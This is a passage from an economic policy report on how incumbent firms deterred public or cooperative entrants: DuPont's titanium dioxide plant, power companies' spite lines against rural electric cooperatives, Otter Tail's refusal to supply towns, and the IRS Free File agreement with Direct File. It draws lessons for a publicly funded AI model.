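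The commissioners decided the case on DuPont's conduct. The Commission's lawyers admitted that no part of the strategy was unlawful by itself but argued that the combination was. The commissioners replied that DuPont had the lowest costs and had built plants of efficient size, no larger than its forecasts justified. It had not sold below cost, made false announcements or bound customers with contracts, and it had no duty to license its process. In their view, making DuPont build a smaller plant, or none, would have penalized it for its technical success. They distinguished the case from Alcoa's partly because Alcoa already had 90 percent of its market and had added capacity repeatedly over many years.

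The commissioners put too much weight on DuPont's lack of idle capacity when they contrasted it with the incumbent in Spence's model. In Dixit's model, an incumbent can deter entry without idle capacity. In *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, Rosenbaum used cost and market data from the titanium dioxide industry to argue that the low-cost firm could have expanded enough to keep the price low enough that its rivals would not grow.

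It is harder to say what DuPont should have done instead. William Shepherd, the economist who testified for the Commission's lawyers, said DuPont could do whatever it wanted so long as it did not choose a strategy that turned the industry into a virtual monopoly. That standard gives a manager little guidance on how large a plant to build. Shepherd's more practical suggestion was that DuPont license the process for a fee, which would have lowered costs across the industry and still paid DuPont for its invention.

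### Did the plant need the higher price?

The commissioners believed that De Lisle made sense whether or not DuPont could later raise prices. The economist Pankaj Ghemawat tested this belief with DuPont's own projections in *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*. Ideally, he would have compared DuPont's growth plan with the best growth plan it could have followed without the 3 percent price gain. Nobody knows what that plan would have been, so he kept the growth plan's capacity and sales but used the long-run prices from the plan to maintain market share.

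The result depends on the discount rate, the annual rate at which a company marks down money it will receive later. With the higher prices DuPont expected, the growth plan was worth more than the plan to maintain share at any discount rate below 19.6 percent. DuPont chose growth, so it presumably used a rate below that. The higher prices were worth $42 million at 19.6 percent and more at lower rates. Without them, the growth plan was worth more only at rates below 13.2 percent. If DuPont's rate was between 13.2 and 19.6 percent, it chose growth only because it expected higher prices.

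The slides are too confident that the rate lay there. They treat it as almost certain because the safest corporate bonds paid 7.3 to 8.8 percent, but a factory is riskier than a bond and has to earn more, and the conclusion depends on how much more. Adding 4 percentage points for risk gives a rate between 11.3 and 12.8 percent, at which De Lisle was worth building anyway, while adding 6 points gives 13.3 to 14.8 percent, at which it was not. Ghemawat's substitute plan may also exaggerate the importance of the price gain, since a company that expected lower prices could have built a smaller plant or waited. Still, a gain of 3 percent on every pound sold was evidently large enough to matter.

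Ghemawat also had a theory of why the larger of two firms would build the next plant even without a cost advantage. Suppose customers will buy 10 units at any price up to 1. One firm can make 7 units and the other 4, and one more unit of capacity is to be built. The firms then compete on price.

| Who builds the extra unit | Larger firm's expected revenue | Smaller firm's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
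| Larger firm (capacities 8 and 4) | 6 | 3 |
| Smaller firm (capacities 7 and 5) | 5 | 3.57 |

The extra unit is worth 1 to the larger firm and 0.57 to the smaller, so the larger firm would outbid its rival for it because it has more sales to protect from a price war. But if customers wanted all 12 units, both firms could charge the full price and the unit would be worth the same to each. The larger firm's motive to build first therefore depends on expecting spare capacity. In 1972 DuPont's planners expected a shortage, but by the summer of 1975 the industry was running at about 70 percent of capacity. On this reasoning, the 1975 decision to continue with De Lisle is more suspicious than the original plan.

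### How often chemical companies build to deter

DuPont attracted attention because its internal documents were so explicit, and other producers may have behaved differently. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) studied 38 chemical products using individual cases and statistical models of when firms invest. He found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry, and that they generally invested much as entrants did. If deterrence had been a common aim, incumbents should have been more willing to build than entrants facing the same demand.

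Lieberman's *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987) studied 39 product industries after a new firm entered. In highly concentrated industries, incumbents invested faster after the entry but cut back when another incumbent expanded. Less concentrated industries showed no such difference. Rising demand could explain why incumbents expanded at the same time as an entrant, but not why they cut back when another incumbent expanded.

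In *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, Gilbert and Lieberman (1987) studied 24 chemical products and found that when one firm invested, its rivals became temporarily less likely to expand. Large firms tended to maintain their market shares rather than permanently increase them. Investing early mainly helped a firm avoid building at the same time as its rivals.

Chemical plants are expensive and hard to put to other uses, so building capacity should be a good way to deter entry in this industry. Lieberman seldom found companies using it this way, which is a good reason not to assume deterrence elsewhere. However, a search for excess capacity would miss the kind of deterrence Dixit described, and no study of this sort can count the companies that considered entering and gave up. A public provider entering a concentrated market should probably worry more about what incumbents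 do after it enters than about what they built beforehand.

### Evidence that would reveal deterrence

The most direct evidence of deterrence is an investment that is profitable only because it keeps rivals away. DuPont's planners told the executive committee that the De Lisle plant had to run at a high rate within three or four years to be viable. They also thought that a plant delayed until competitors had expanded would take about ten years to fill. But in a market with room for only one large plant, any such plant would lose money if a rival also built one, whatever the owner's motives. An investigator should ask whether the company would have built the same plant at the same time if it could not have changed its rivals' plans. A clear "no" would show that the investment was profitable because of its effect on rivals, but not that it harmed customers, since a deterring firm may still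 charge less than the rivals it keeps out would have.

It is easier to check whether capacity exceeds the company's own forecasts. If it does, that suggests deterrence, unless the company wanted a reserve for unexpected demand. Capacity in line with the forecasts is weaker evidence of ordinary growth than the commissioners supposed, because a company that expects to keep rivals out will count their customers in its forecast, as DuPont did when it predicted a 56 percent share. It is more useful to compare capacity with what the company expected to sell if its rivals went ahead with their own plans. An idle plant is weak evidence of deterrence without the earlier forecasts. For example, by late 1977 DuPont had spent or committed $140 million on De Lisle and was considering finishing the plant and leaving it closed for a while, because demand had not recovered.

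Internal documents in which managers discussed rivals' plans were central to the DuPont case. "Without the documents," one of the Commission's lawyers told the Washington Monthly, "there would have been no point to this case." Such documents can show what managers knew and wanted, but every competent company studies its competitors, and managers writing these documents may be trying to win an internal argument. DuPont's planners thought competitors were unlikely to expand if De Lisle were delayed by a year, yet when they were competing with other departments for funds, they told the executive committee that any delay would encourage others to build. Managers who know that investigators read old files will also write less down, so a lack of incriminating documents does not clear a company.

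Timing can mislead when an investigator looks at only one pair of dates. DuPont announced its De Lisle project in November 1973, and Kerr-McGee announced a 50,000-ton plant at Mobile, Alabama, in May 1974. DuPont approved the first $8 million for De Lisle that July, which could look like a reply to Kerr-McGee if the earlier announcement were overlooked. Kerr-McGee postponed its plant indefinitely in October 1975, the same month DuPont's planners asked the executive committee to continue with De Lisle. DuPont may have scared Kerr-McGee off, as DuPont's planners later suggested it could, or the recession may have been enough. Timing is more convincing when a company had no project until a rival announced one, and when this happens repeatedly.

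A company can discourage rivals without spending much by exaggerating its plans, if the rivals believe it. In July 1974 DuPont's press release described the $8 million as money for a "detailed design", while its internal request was for a partial one. The commissioners thought that experienced managers would not be fooled, since the release gave the amount. DuPont also had to inform customers who feared another shortage and officials who had to issue permits. When a company announces more than it has committed to spend, this shows that it wanted to appear more committed than it was, but it may have been trying to impress investors or customers. Bluffing can also lose a company customers. The planners warned that if DuPont cancelled De Lisle, customers would believe that it had held off competitors "on a false premise" and would turn to other suppliers.

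A company that is only meeting demand has little reason to treat a rival it might still discourage differently from one that is certain to enter. Lieberman's comparison of newcomers with fellow incumbents rests on a similar idea, and economists have taken the same approach to airline fares on routes a rival might enter. For AI, one could compare an incumbent's prices and investment in countries where the legislature has already funded a public model with those in countries where it is still deciding. If the incumbent acts more aggressively in the undecided countries, that would point towards deterrence. But those countries might also be larger or faster-growing markets, so the comparison would have to be between similar countries.

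| Evidence | Records needed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Investment that pays only if rivals stay out | Board papers, investment appraisals, discount rates | Returns with and without an effect on rivals |
| Capacity beyond forecasts | Forecasts made before the decision, utilisation logs | Capacity and expected sales if rivals build |
| Papers about rivals | Planning documents, including drafts | What planners believed and what they told the board |
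| Timing | Dated approvals, permit applications, supplier orders | Start of the project and the rival's announcement |
| Exaggerated announcements | Press releases, approved budgets, contracts | Announced and committed spending |
| Different treatment of rivals | Prices and capacity in each market | Markets where entry is certain and where it is in doubt |

Outsiders can make the last comparison, and part of the one on timing, from public information. The rest requires documents. The Commission could demand them from DuPont, but a ministry planning a public model or the members of a cooperative usually cannot demand such documents. Contracts are especially important when a company reserves capacity from a supplier instead of building it, because they show whether the company could cheaply cancel the order or resell the capacity.

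## Rural electric cooperatives: blocked routes and refused supply

DuPont's rivals were for-profit chemical companies, whereas the power companies of the 1930s faced farmers who had set up cooperatives to supply themselves with electricity, usually because the power companies had declined to serve them. The farmers had little money and no experience of the business, and they had to buy most of their power from the companies they were competing with.

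### Why most farms had no electricity

In 1935 about 11 percent of American farms had electricity from a central power station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, a history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that lent to the cooperatives. NRECA, the cooperatives' national trade association, puts the share in Germany and Japan at 90 percent. Power companies estimated that a mile of line cost as much as $2,000, and it might reach only one or two American farms. The companies generally made farmers pay for the line and then charged them more for electricity than they charged customers in town.

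Nobody else was trying to supply these farms, so the companies had no entrant to deter. They held back because they doubted that farmers would use enough electricity to cover the cost. *Private Utility Propaganda and the Creation of Wisconsin REA News* (O'Malley, 1991) quotes Hudson Reed, an engineer at a Philadelphia utility, who told the industry's 1935 convention that only large poultry and dairy farms, about a tenth of the total, could pay for it. Weak competition probably contributed. *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik, 2020) cites the historian John Neufeld's argument that power companies had hurried to claim territory in the cities but felt less pressure to expand into the countryside once large holding companies had bought many of them.

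The usual account may still be unfair to the companies. The historian Richard Hirsh found that they quadrupled the number of electrified farms between 1923 and 1933, and that enthusiasts within the industry built up much of the knowledge that the federal programme later used. A review of his book *Powering American Farms* (2023) in the *Indiana Magazine of History* accepts that the companies did not wholly ignore farms but complains that Hirsh often takes their promoters at their word. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) partly supports both views. The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2 percent in 1925 to 10 percent in 1930, then barely moved until 1935. The companies were connecting farms quickly, though from a low base, until the Depression, after which most farmers faced a long wait.

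### Lending to the farmers instead

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935. Its first head, the engineer Morris Cooke, had hoped to lend mainly to power companies. In July the companies proposed to build lines for at least $1,356 a mile, the magazine Asterisk reports, and told Cooke that there were "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm operations that are not served". Cooke thought their plans cost too much and covered too little. In August he rejected Wisconsin Power & Light's application for $260,000 to connect 642 customers along 200 miles, saying that the company only wanted short extensions to profitable customers. The plan's density does not support this claim, since 3.2 customers a mile was typical of later cooperative projects. But those projects cost about $920 a mile, and the company wanted $1,300. The power companies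 objected to REA loans because the loans restricted what they could do and charge.

Cooke turned to cooperatives, and the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 required REA to give preference to them and to public bodies. The Act also limited the loans to serving rural people who did not yet have central-station service. This protected power companies from subsidised competition for their existing customers, and it also let a company remove a farm from a cooperative's territory by connecting it first.

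To get a loan, farmers had to incorporate, elect directors, collect a $5 fee from each member and find a cheap supply of wholesale power. REA was likely to approve a line if the farmers could sign up three members a mile. A typical loan was $230,000, to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers.

### Spite lines

A power company could ruin such a project by building a short line through its most densely populated part. Suppose 300 of the 800 customers live along 50 of the 250 miles, and the company connects them. The cooperative then has 500 customers on 200 miles, or 2.5 a mile, which is below REA's usual threshold. Each remaining customer's share of the loan repayments rises by 28 percent. If REA refuses the loan, the remaining 500 households stay without power.

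The cooperatives called these "spite lines". In May 1937 John Carmody, who had succeeded Cooke that February, said they had "seriously handicapped and even destroyed" some of the projects organised under the Act. The student history site *Sparks Fly* quotes the remark from the New York Times. Harry Slattery, who ran REA from 1939 to 1945, later gave figures for its first five years, which O'Malley reprints. In those five years, 192 cooperatives reported losing 15,000 miles of line and 40,000 customers, and eight new cooperatives collapsed. He also cited an estimate that spite lines had left 100,000 consumers without power.

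REA had 678 borrowers by mid-1939, so roughly a quarter of the cooperatives reported losses but only about 1 percent failed. Slattery was not neutral, and the cooperatives had reason to blame the companies for their difficulties, but his count leaves out farmers who gave up before they had organised. His totals come to 2.7 lost customers a mile, fewer than on a typical project, although the companies had supposedly taken the best roads. The mileage may include poorer roads that the cooperatives abandoned after losing their best customers.

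The companies also built many ordinary lines. According to Time's *Electrified Thumb*, they had added about 400,000 customers between REA's start and the late 1930s, while REA had added about 250,000. Carmody told the magazine that many of the 400,000 came from lines built overnight to take the best customers from planned cooperatives. But a company might also have built because REA had shown how to do it cheaply, or because it had already planned to expand there and now had to hurry. A line that reached paying customers could make money even if the cooperative survived.

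The best evidence of deterrence is the timing. Companies that had refused farmers for years repeatedly started building lines to them soon after a cooperative organised. Cheaper construction would also have produced new lines where nobody was planning a cooperative. Comparing the number of company lines in similar counties with and without a proposed cooperative would be a stronger test. However, farmers along a spite line did get electricity sooner, so the threat of a cooperative helped some farmers who never joined one.

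Spite lines worked because a farm needs only one power line and REA could not lend money to build a second. AI customers can easily use two models at once, so a company would need something like a long exclusive contract to close off a market in the same way.

### Rumours, certificates and taxes

Power companies also tried to persuade farmers not to join. Canvassers went from farm to farm saying that anyone who joined was in effect mortgaging the farm to the government, though members risked only their $5. Company representatives asked loaded questions at organising meetings, and Kitchens and Fishback conclude that the fears they raised stalled some cooperatives and prevented others. In July 1936, 23 residents of Richland County, Wisconsin, told the state's utility commission in a petition that they did not want to join a venture "that was bound to fail". They had some reason for caution,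 as many farm cooperatives had failed in the 1920s.

The industry had already campaigned against public power in the 1920s. Federal Trade Commission investigators estimated that utilities spent $25 million to $30 million a year on paid advertising, though this presumably included ordinary advertisements for their service. A member of the industry's Illinois committee proposed to "pin the Bolshevik idea" on a senator who favoured public ownership rather than reason with him. REA countered the industry's publicity by sending its own staff to farm meetings and, from 1938, by touring the country with demonstrations of electric farm equipment. In July 1940, Wisconsin's cooperatives started a newspaper to answer the companies' claims and sent it to 13,050 households.

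State law was another obstacle. In 1936 most states required a cooperative to obtain a "certificate of convenience and necessity" from the utility commission before it put up lines. This rule kept two companies from stringing wires down the same road, but it also gave established companies, which had cultivated the commissioners for years, a chance to delay a newcomer. State law also limited towns that might have helped. In Illinois, a municipal system that wanted to build more than half a mile beyond the town boundary had to comply with a complicated set of statutes. The National Tax Equality Association, a lobby group for the private utilities, pressed legislatures for taxes high enough to cripple the cooperatives.

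In 1937 REA's lawyers drafted a model state law that authorised electric cooperatives and exempted them from commission regulation. They argued that members did not need a regulator because they could vote out their directors. By 1940, 23 states had adopted some version of the law. According to NRECA, the supreme courts of Washington, in July 1939, and Utah, in March 1940, accepted the same argument and ruled that a cooperative was not a public utility and needed no regulation.

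### The price of wholesale power

A power company could also stop a cooperative just by quoting a high price for wholesale power. Power accounted for about three quarters of REA borrowers' payments. REA wanted a rate of about 1 cent per kilowatt hour and refused to lend if the quoted rate would keep the cooperative from covering its costs. A difference of a fraction of a cent could decide whether a project went ahead.

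The best-documented case comes from Meadville, Pennsylvania, in 1936. The local power company was charging a high wholesale price and had begun to build spite lines to farmers it had long refused to serve. Carmody, then Cooke's deputy, went there and told a newspaper reporter that REA would build a generating plant in the town. The next morning REA's general counsel telephoned to say that it would not. Carmody reminded him that the 1936 Act allowed loans for generators. In a 1960 interview that NRECA recounts, Carmody said that the company soon offered cheaper power and settled the dispute over the spite lines. This is his own account, given more than twenty years later, and he took credit for the outcome.

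In the theory of entry deterrence, the incumbent usually makes the threat. Here the entrant's lender, the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), threatened to finance a generating plant. The threat was believable because the law allowed the loan and REA had money. REA rarely had to carry out such threats in the early years, when generating plants accounted for about 3.7 percent of its lending. It recalled that merely suggesting a plant was sometimes enough to bring prices down.

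After the war, cooperatives joined together to build large plants. They produced about 15 percent of their own power in 1960 and 26 percent in 1970. The average wholesale price they paid fell from 1.14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1954 to 0.85 cents in 1964, though bigger power stations were lowering costs for everyone.

Power companies fought these plants too. In June 1961 REA agreed to lend up to $60.2 million to an Indiana cooperative that would supply sixteen others. Two companies went to court to block the project, and an appeals court did not lift an injunction against it until 1969, in *Public Service Company of Indiana v. Hamil*.

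### Cheaper lines and protected territory

REA's engineers made lines cheaper to build, which gave the cooperatives an advantage the companies had not expected. They used stronger wire, which cut the number of poles from about 30 a mile to 18, and left crossarms off simple lines. Specialised crews followed one another along the road, one digging holes and the next raising poles. Nine projects finished by the end of 1936 cost an average of $941 a mile, and by 1939 the average was below $825. The light construction also held up when an ice storm hit eastern Iowa in the winter of 1938. The storm brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles but broke only one pole on the REA-financed lines.

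Farmers let the cooperatives run wires across their land for free. The REA loans ran for 25 years at about 3 percent, and Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the low rate was worth about 19 percent of the amount borrowed, compared with an ordinary farm mortgage. At the end of 1942, less than 1 percent of borrowers were behind on repaying principal. The government later subsidised the new aluminium companies too, but it got back nearly all the money it lent through the REA.

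Despite their low costs, early cooperatives also skipped remote houses because they had debts to repay. One Georgia farmer, told that an extension to his house would cost $165, spent $50 to roll the house across the fields to the line. In 1944 Congress cut the interest rate on cooperatives' loans to 2 percent and allowed 35 years for repayment. In return it expected them to reach all of rural America, a policy known as area coverage.

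*Electric Co-operatives* (Cooper, 2008) describes area coverage as serving everyone in an area at the same price and on the same terms. Customers on densely populated roads then help pay to serve those on sparsely populated ones, so a rival can profit by taking only the densely populated roads. Cooperatives therefore sought exclusive territories, which nearly every American electricity distributor now has. Rules that had once helped power companies keep cooperatives out came to protect the cooperatives.

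This protection has had drawbacks. Cooper, then a congressman from Tennessee, reported that cooperatives' rates averaged 9 percent above those of neighbouring private companies, and that one Alabama cooperative had held no board elections for 38 years. The higher rates are not surprising, because cooperatives have seven customers per mile of line and private companies have about 35. More troubling, he reported that between 1985 and 1995 cooperatives used a common fund to defeat 105 takeover attempts and territorial challenges, although some of the would-be buyers had offered members cash and lower rates.

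### What the programme achieved

| Year | Farms with central-station electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% | Kitchens and Fishback |
| 1935 | 10.9% | Rural Electrification Administration |
| 1944 | 42% | O'Malley |
| June 1949 | 78% | Rural Electrification Administration |
| 1956 | 96% | Asterisk |

The share of farms with electricity passed 90 percent in the early 1950s, and private companies connected many of them. The columnist Judson King, who supported public power, wrote in 1944 that private companies had electrified as many farms since 1935 as the cooperatives had. Some of the companies' expansion would have come anyway as the economy recovered, but in 1935 they had said that hardly any farms still needed service.

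Kitchens and Fishback estimated the effects of the REA loans by comparing 1,377 mostly rural counties around 1930 and around 1940. They controlled for other New Deal spending and for each county's distance from existing power lines, because REA preferred projects close to the grid. Where REA had lent, the average loan was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars. A loan of that size raised the value of a county's farm output by about 3 percent, reduced the fall in the value of land and buildings, and accounted for about 13 percent of the fall in infant mortality. They also found that the counties that received loans had not already been doing better in the 1920s.

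That check cannot rule out another advantage that appeared in the 1930s, such as better local leadership, which would have helped farmers both to organise and to recover. The estimates also include any lines that power companies built nearby in response to the cooperatives, so they measure what a county gained when a cooperative could enter. This is more useful to a government considering a new entrant than the effect of the cooperative's own wires.

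### Otter Tail and the towns

Towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems also needed to buy wholesale power from a company that opposed their plans. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled on what the company could legally do to stop them.

Otter Tail supplied 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. Each town had room for only one set of local wires, and the town gave Otter Tail a franchise to run them for ten to twenty years. When the franchise expired, the town could set up a municipal system. Between 1945 and 1970, twelve towns debated doing this, and only three did.

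Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, asked Otter Tail for wholesale power, which it could have supplied but refused to sell. Several cooperatives and the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that sold power from dams, were willing to supply the towns but could deliver only over Otter Tail's lines. Otter Tail refused to carry, or "wheel," the power, citing clauses in its contracts that barred the use of its lines to supply towns it had served. Elbow Lake had to build its own generating plant, and Hankinson never set up its system. Two South Dakota towns, Colman and Aurora, could get power by another route, so Otter Tail used lawsuits to delay them.

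Otter Tail could have earned money by selling or carrying the power. Refusing was profitable only if it kept the towns as retail customers, so the evidence of deterrence is clearer than it was for DuPont's plant. Otter Tail did have a business reason, which was its fear that town after town would leave and the company would decline. The trial court found that the evidence did not support this forecast. Justice William Douglas, writing for a majority of four, added that the law expects a company to protect itself with better service and lower costs. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of the lines to keep its monopoly.

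Three justices disagreed, pointing out that Congress had considered making utilities carry power for others in 1935 and had dropped the idea. The majority sent the question of the lawsuits back to the trial court because a company is entitled to sue unless its suits are a sham, and the trial court found that these were.

### How far a monopolist must still deal with rivals

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the duty to deal with rivals without overruling *Otter Tail*. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped selling a joint ticket with a smaller rival after years of doing so profitably. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's rivals complained that Verizon gave those rivals poor access to its telephone network. The Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability for monopolists, and reasoned that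 forced sharing can discourage both sides from investing and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. It distinguished *Otter Tail*, where the power company already sold the same service to other customers, from *Trinko*, where Verizon had opened the disputed parts of its network only because a statute required it.

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply a rival does not break the law by charging it a high wholesale price while keeping its own retail price low. The decision largely undermines Hand's finding that Alcoa had unlawfully squeezed rival makers of aluminium sheet. A cooperative in Meadville's position would now have to prove that the company had a duty to sell to it before a court would consider the price.

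Some appeals courts have gone further. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, required proof that the monopolist had ended a profitable arrangement with the rival and that doing so made no business sense except as a way to harm competition. Other judges have read the precedents more favorably to the refused rival. A cloud company that rents chips to the public but turns away a cooperative AI provider would resemble Otter Tail more than Verizon. A company that had never rented chips to anyone could most likely refuse legally.

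Electricity regulators now do much of what the towns asked the courts to do. In 1992 Congress gave federal regulators broad power to order utilities to carry other sellers' power, and in 1996 the regulators required the utilities under their authority to do so on the same terms as for their own.

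## Tax filing in the United States: a public service kept out by agreement

Power companies spent money on lines and lawsuits to keep cooperatives and towns out. American tax-software companies used a cheaper method, an agreement with a possible public rival. In 2002 they agreed to offer free online tax filing to part of the population, and in exchange the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, agreed not to offer a free service of its own. The IRS did not open one until 2024, and the government closed it after two tax seasons.

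Americans file about 146 million individual income tax returns a year, most of them using commercial software or a paid preparer. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block are the largest sellers of tax software.

### The bargain of 2002

In 1998 Congress asked the IRS to work with private companies to get 80 percent of returns filed electronically by 2007. President George W. Bush's budget office later told the IRS to provide free online filing, and in 2002 the Treasury Secretary asked it to do so in partnership with the industry, according to *The Economics of IRS Free File* (2019), which the nonprofit research organisation MITRE wrote for the IRS. To persuade companies to join, the IRS agreed not to compete with them, CBS News reported at the time.

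In the IRS's *Free Online Electronic Tax Filing Agreement* (2002), the companies agreed to offer free filing to at least 60 percent of taxpayers, or up to 78 million people by the Treasury Department's count. The IRS agreed to link to their offers from its website and said it "will not compete with the Consortium" in providing free online filing.

On paper, the IRS could easily break this promise. It could leave the agreement on twelve months' notice without giving a reason. But if it decided to offer its own service, it had to tell the companies at once, and they could then withdraw their free offers. If it told them between mid-October and the end of December, they could leave immediately, just before the tax season. The IRS would therefore have needed a service ready to replace any offers it lost.

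The industry openly valued the deal for limiting government competition. According to Nextgov's *IRS makes online tax prep deal* (2002), a computer trade association welcomed it as a win for its campaign against public bodies "sliding into e-commerce". The companies' lawyer, Stephen Ryan, later told Government Technology that the programme "keeps government out of tax preparation". Some people outside the industry may have wanted to keep government out on principle. In the *Responses to Federal Register Notice on Free Internet Filing Agreement*, one supporter of the deal called a federal role in tax preparation a costly mistake, while another commenter wanted the IRS to put its own forms online.

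Private companies that agree to stay out of each other's markets usually break antitrust law. The Justice Department reviewed this agreement in October 2002 and said it did not intend to challenge it at that time.

In 2002 the promise covered only free services from the IRS. A later memorandum, which Law Street Media quotes, said the federal government had pledged "to not enter the tax return software and e-file services marketplace", whether free or paid.

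### Who could file for free, and who did

In 2005 the two sides changed the target to the 70 percent of taxpayers with the lowest incomes. The income limit was $84,000 for 2024 returns and rose to $89,000 for the 2026 season, according to Hooray News' *IRS Free File Has an $89,000 Income Cap* (2026). Individual companies could set narrower conditions. In 2019 TurboTax's free offer covered incomes only up to $34,000, and H&R Block's was open only to people aged 17 to 51.

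Few people used the programme, which the IRS calls Free File. The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) estimates that 98 million households or individuals could have used it for their 2024 returns, and 2.7 million (2.8 percent) did. The share was 2.4 percent in 2019, according to *Just 2% Of Eligible Taxpayers Used Free Program, TIGTA Finds* (Moroses, 2020).

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, found that 34.5 million people eligible for Free File used commercial products outside the program in 2019. Of these, 20.4 million filed for free with the companies' ordinary free products, and 14.1 million paid a fee. About 9 million of those who paid did not know about Free File or how to reach it.

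MITRE found that several of the companies had made Free File hard to find by adding code to keep search engines from listing their Free File pages. The companies' commercial products got about thirty-two times as much traffic as Free File. MITRE linked this gap to the code, though famous brands and more than $17 million of search advertising in one season must also have contributed. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, quotes TIGTA's finding that two people in the same tax situation could pay different amounts "based solely on" whether they arrived through the IRS website or a search engine.

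MITRE called such tactics common and legal. But The American Prospect reports that Michelle Henry, then Pennsylvania's attorney general, called Intuit's advertising deceptive and illegal.

Steering customers to paid products would have been profitable even if the IRS could never have entered the market, so it is not in itself entry deterrence. But it made the bargain with the IRS much cheaper to keep, because the companies could truthfully advertise free filing for 70 percent of taxpayers while providing it through the programme to fewer than 3 percent.

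### What the promise was worth

MITRE doubted that the companies offered free filing to keep the IRS out. It considered IRS entry a "non-credible threat" because the government had told the agency to work with the industry, and the agency could not afford to compete with companies that large. MITRE thought the companies took part mainly for the marketing. The IRS listed them on its website for free, and a customer who filed for free one year might earn more and pay the next.

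Marketing is a good explanation for the free offers, but it doesn't explain why the companies wanted the IRS to repeat and widen its promise to stay out of the market. They would have had no reason to want this if they had been sure the IRS would never enter. MITRE itself wrote that the promise allowed the industry to keep its market share. Within five years of MITRE's analysis, the IRS had opened its own service.

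The IRS and the companies had already removed the IRS's promise not to compete in December 2019, when they revised their agreement after a series of articles about the industry by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica's *IRS Reforms Free File Program, Drops Agreement Not to Compete With TurboTax* reports that the new version also barred companies from hiding their free products from search engines. The Hill's *IRS gets new protections for taxpayers in ‘free file’ program* traces the promise to a single sentence in the 2018 memorandum.

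Almost everyone said the deletion hardly mattered. The programme's director, Timothy Hugo, told Tax Notes (2020) that the pledge had become "outdated" and that policy had not changed. The law professor Dennis Ventry, a critic of the programme, thought the companies would not have given up the promise if it had been valuable. Yet H&R Block left Free File in 2020 and Intuit in 2021. The two largest companies may have stayed until then partly because of the promise, though the ban on hiding pages and bad publicity also gave them reasons to leave.

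A version of the agreement still exists for state taxes. According to the Treasury, the companies' organisation tells states that it will offer free state returns if they do not run a competing filing programme. A state with its own free service has less need of a second one, but the condition also means that a state could lose the companies' offer by starting a public service.

### Direct File

In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $15 million to study running its own free filing service. The IRS delivered its study in May 2023, and the Treasury asked it that day to run a pilot. The service, Direct File, opened to the public in March 2024. It guided people through their federal return with questions, as commercial software does. It handled wages, Social Security, unemployment benefits and interest, but not self-employment income or itemised deductions.

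The number of accounts comes from TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), the 2025 rating from Smith and Zucker's *Reviving Direct File* (2026), and the other figures from the Treasury's report.

| | 2024 season | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 12 | 25 |
| Estimated number eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
| Accounts | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
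| Reported cost | $31.8 million | $41 million |
| Cost per return | $226 | $138 |
| Rated excellent or above average | 91% | 94% |

The ratings make the service look better than it was, because the 2024 survey reached only people who had finished and submitted a return. In 2025, 59 percent of people with accounts did not file through Direct File, and some of them found that it did not cover their state or their kind of income. The cost figures are also too low, because they leave out much of the help that other parts of the IRS gave. For the fiscal year that began in October 2024, TIGTA counted $16.2 million of spending by the end of May 2025, compared with an estimate of $61.2 million for the whole year.

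### The case against a public service

David Ransom, a lobbyist for a coalition that includes Intuit and H&R Block, called Direct File "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized" in an interview with NOTUS. Senator Mike Crapo made a similar case in the Senate in April 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren answered him (Congressional Record, 2026).

Crapo cited the Treasury's figure that Direct File cost $138 a return. The IRS had forecast $9 to $16, but for 5 million to 25 million users. Those forecasts imply a fixed cost of $25 million to $35 million a year, plus about $8 for each return. At 296,531 returns, that comes to between $92 and $127 each, so the small number of users explains most of the overrun. Warren replied that a full service would save taxpayers $23 billion a year, but that projection assumes a large number of users, which Direct File never had. *Intuit Helped Limit Americans' Tax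 Filing Options* (Hughes, 2026) compares the cost with Intuit's tax breaks, which have no bearing on whether Direct File was good value.

Demand is therefore the most important question. The Treasury emphasised a 2023 survey in which MITRE asked 1,000 taxpayers how they would file a simple return if their current software were free. Only 15 percent chose a service like Direct File, and 48 percent would have kept their software. But the other 37 percent wanted the IRS to fill in the return for them, so a small majority preferred some kind of IRS service. When MITRE asked about a complex return and software that cost $80, 70 percent chose Direct File, a result the Treasury put in an appendix.

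Direct File also had little chance to reach its users. Only 19 percent of taxpayers in the IRS's 2024 survey had heard of it. Its managers told TIGTA that in February 2025, during its second season, news reports wrongly announced that it had closed. In March they had to stop developing it. Even so, about 0.9 percent of eligible people filed through it that season, compared with 2.8 percent for Free File in its twenty-third. If Direct File's share shows a lack of demand, Free File's share is also low for a program that had run so much longer.

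Crapo also objected that the IRS would be helping to prepare returns that it might later audit. Warren replied that people who used Direct File prepared their own returns, just as TurboTax users do. Her answer is convincing for a service that only asks questions and does the arithmetic. It would be less convincing for the pre-filled returns that many people in MITRE's survey preferred, because taxpayers might not notice a deduction that the IRS had left out.

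Warren did not respond to the complaint that Direct File was unauthorised. Congress had paid for a study, and the IRS then built a service without a law establishing it. The lack of such a law also made the service easier to close.

### How it ended, and what has happened since

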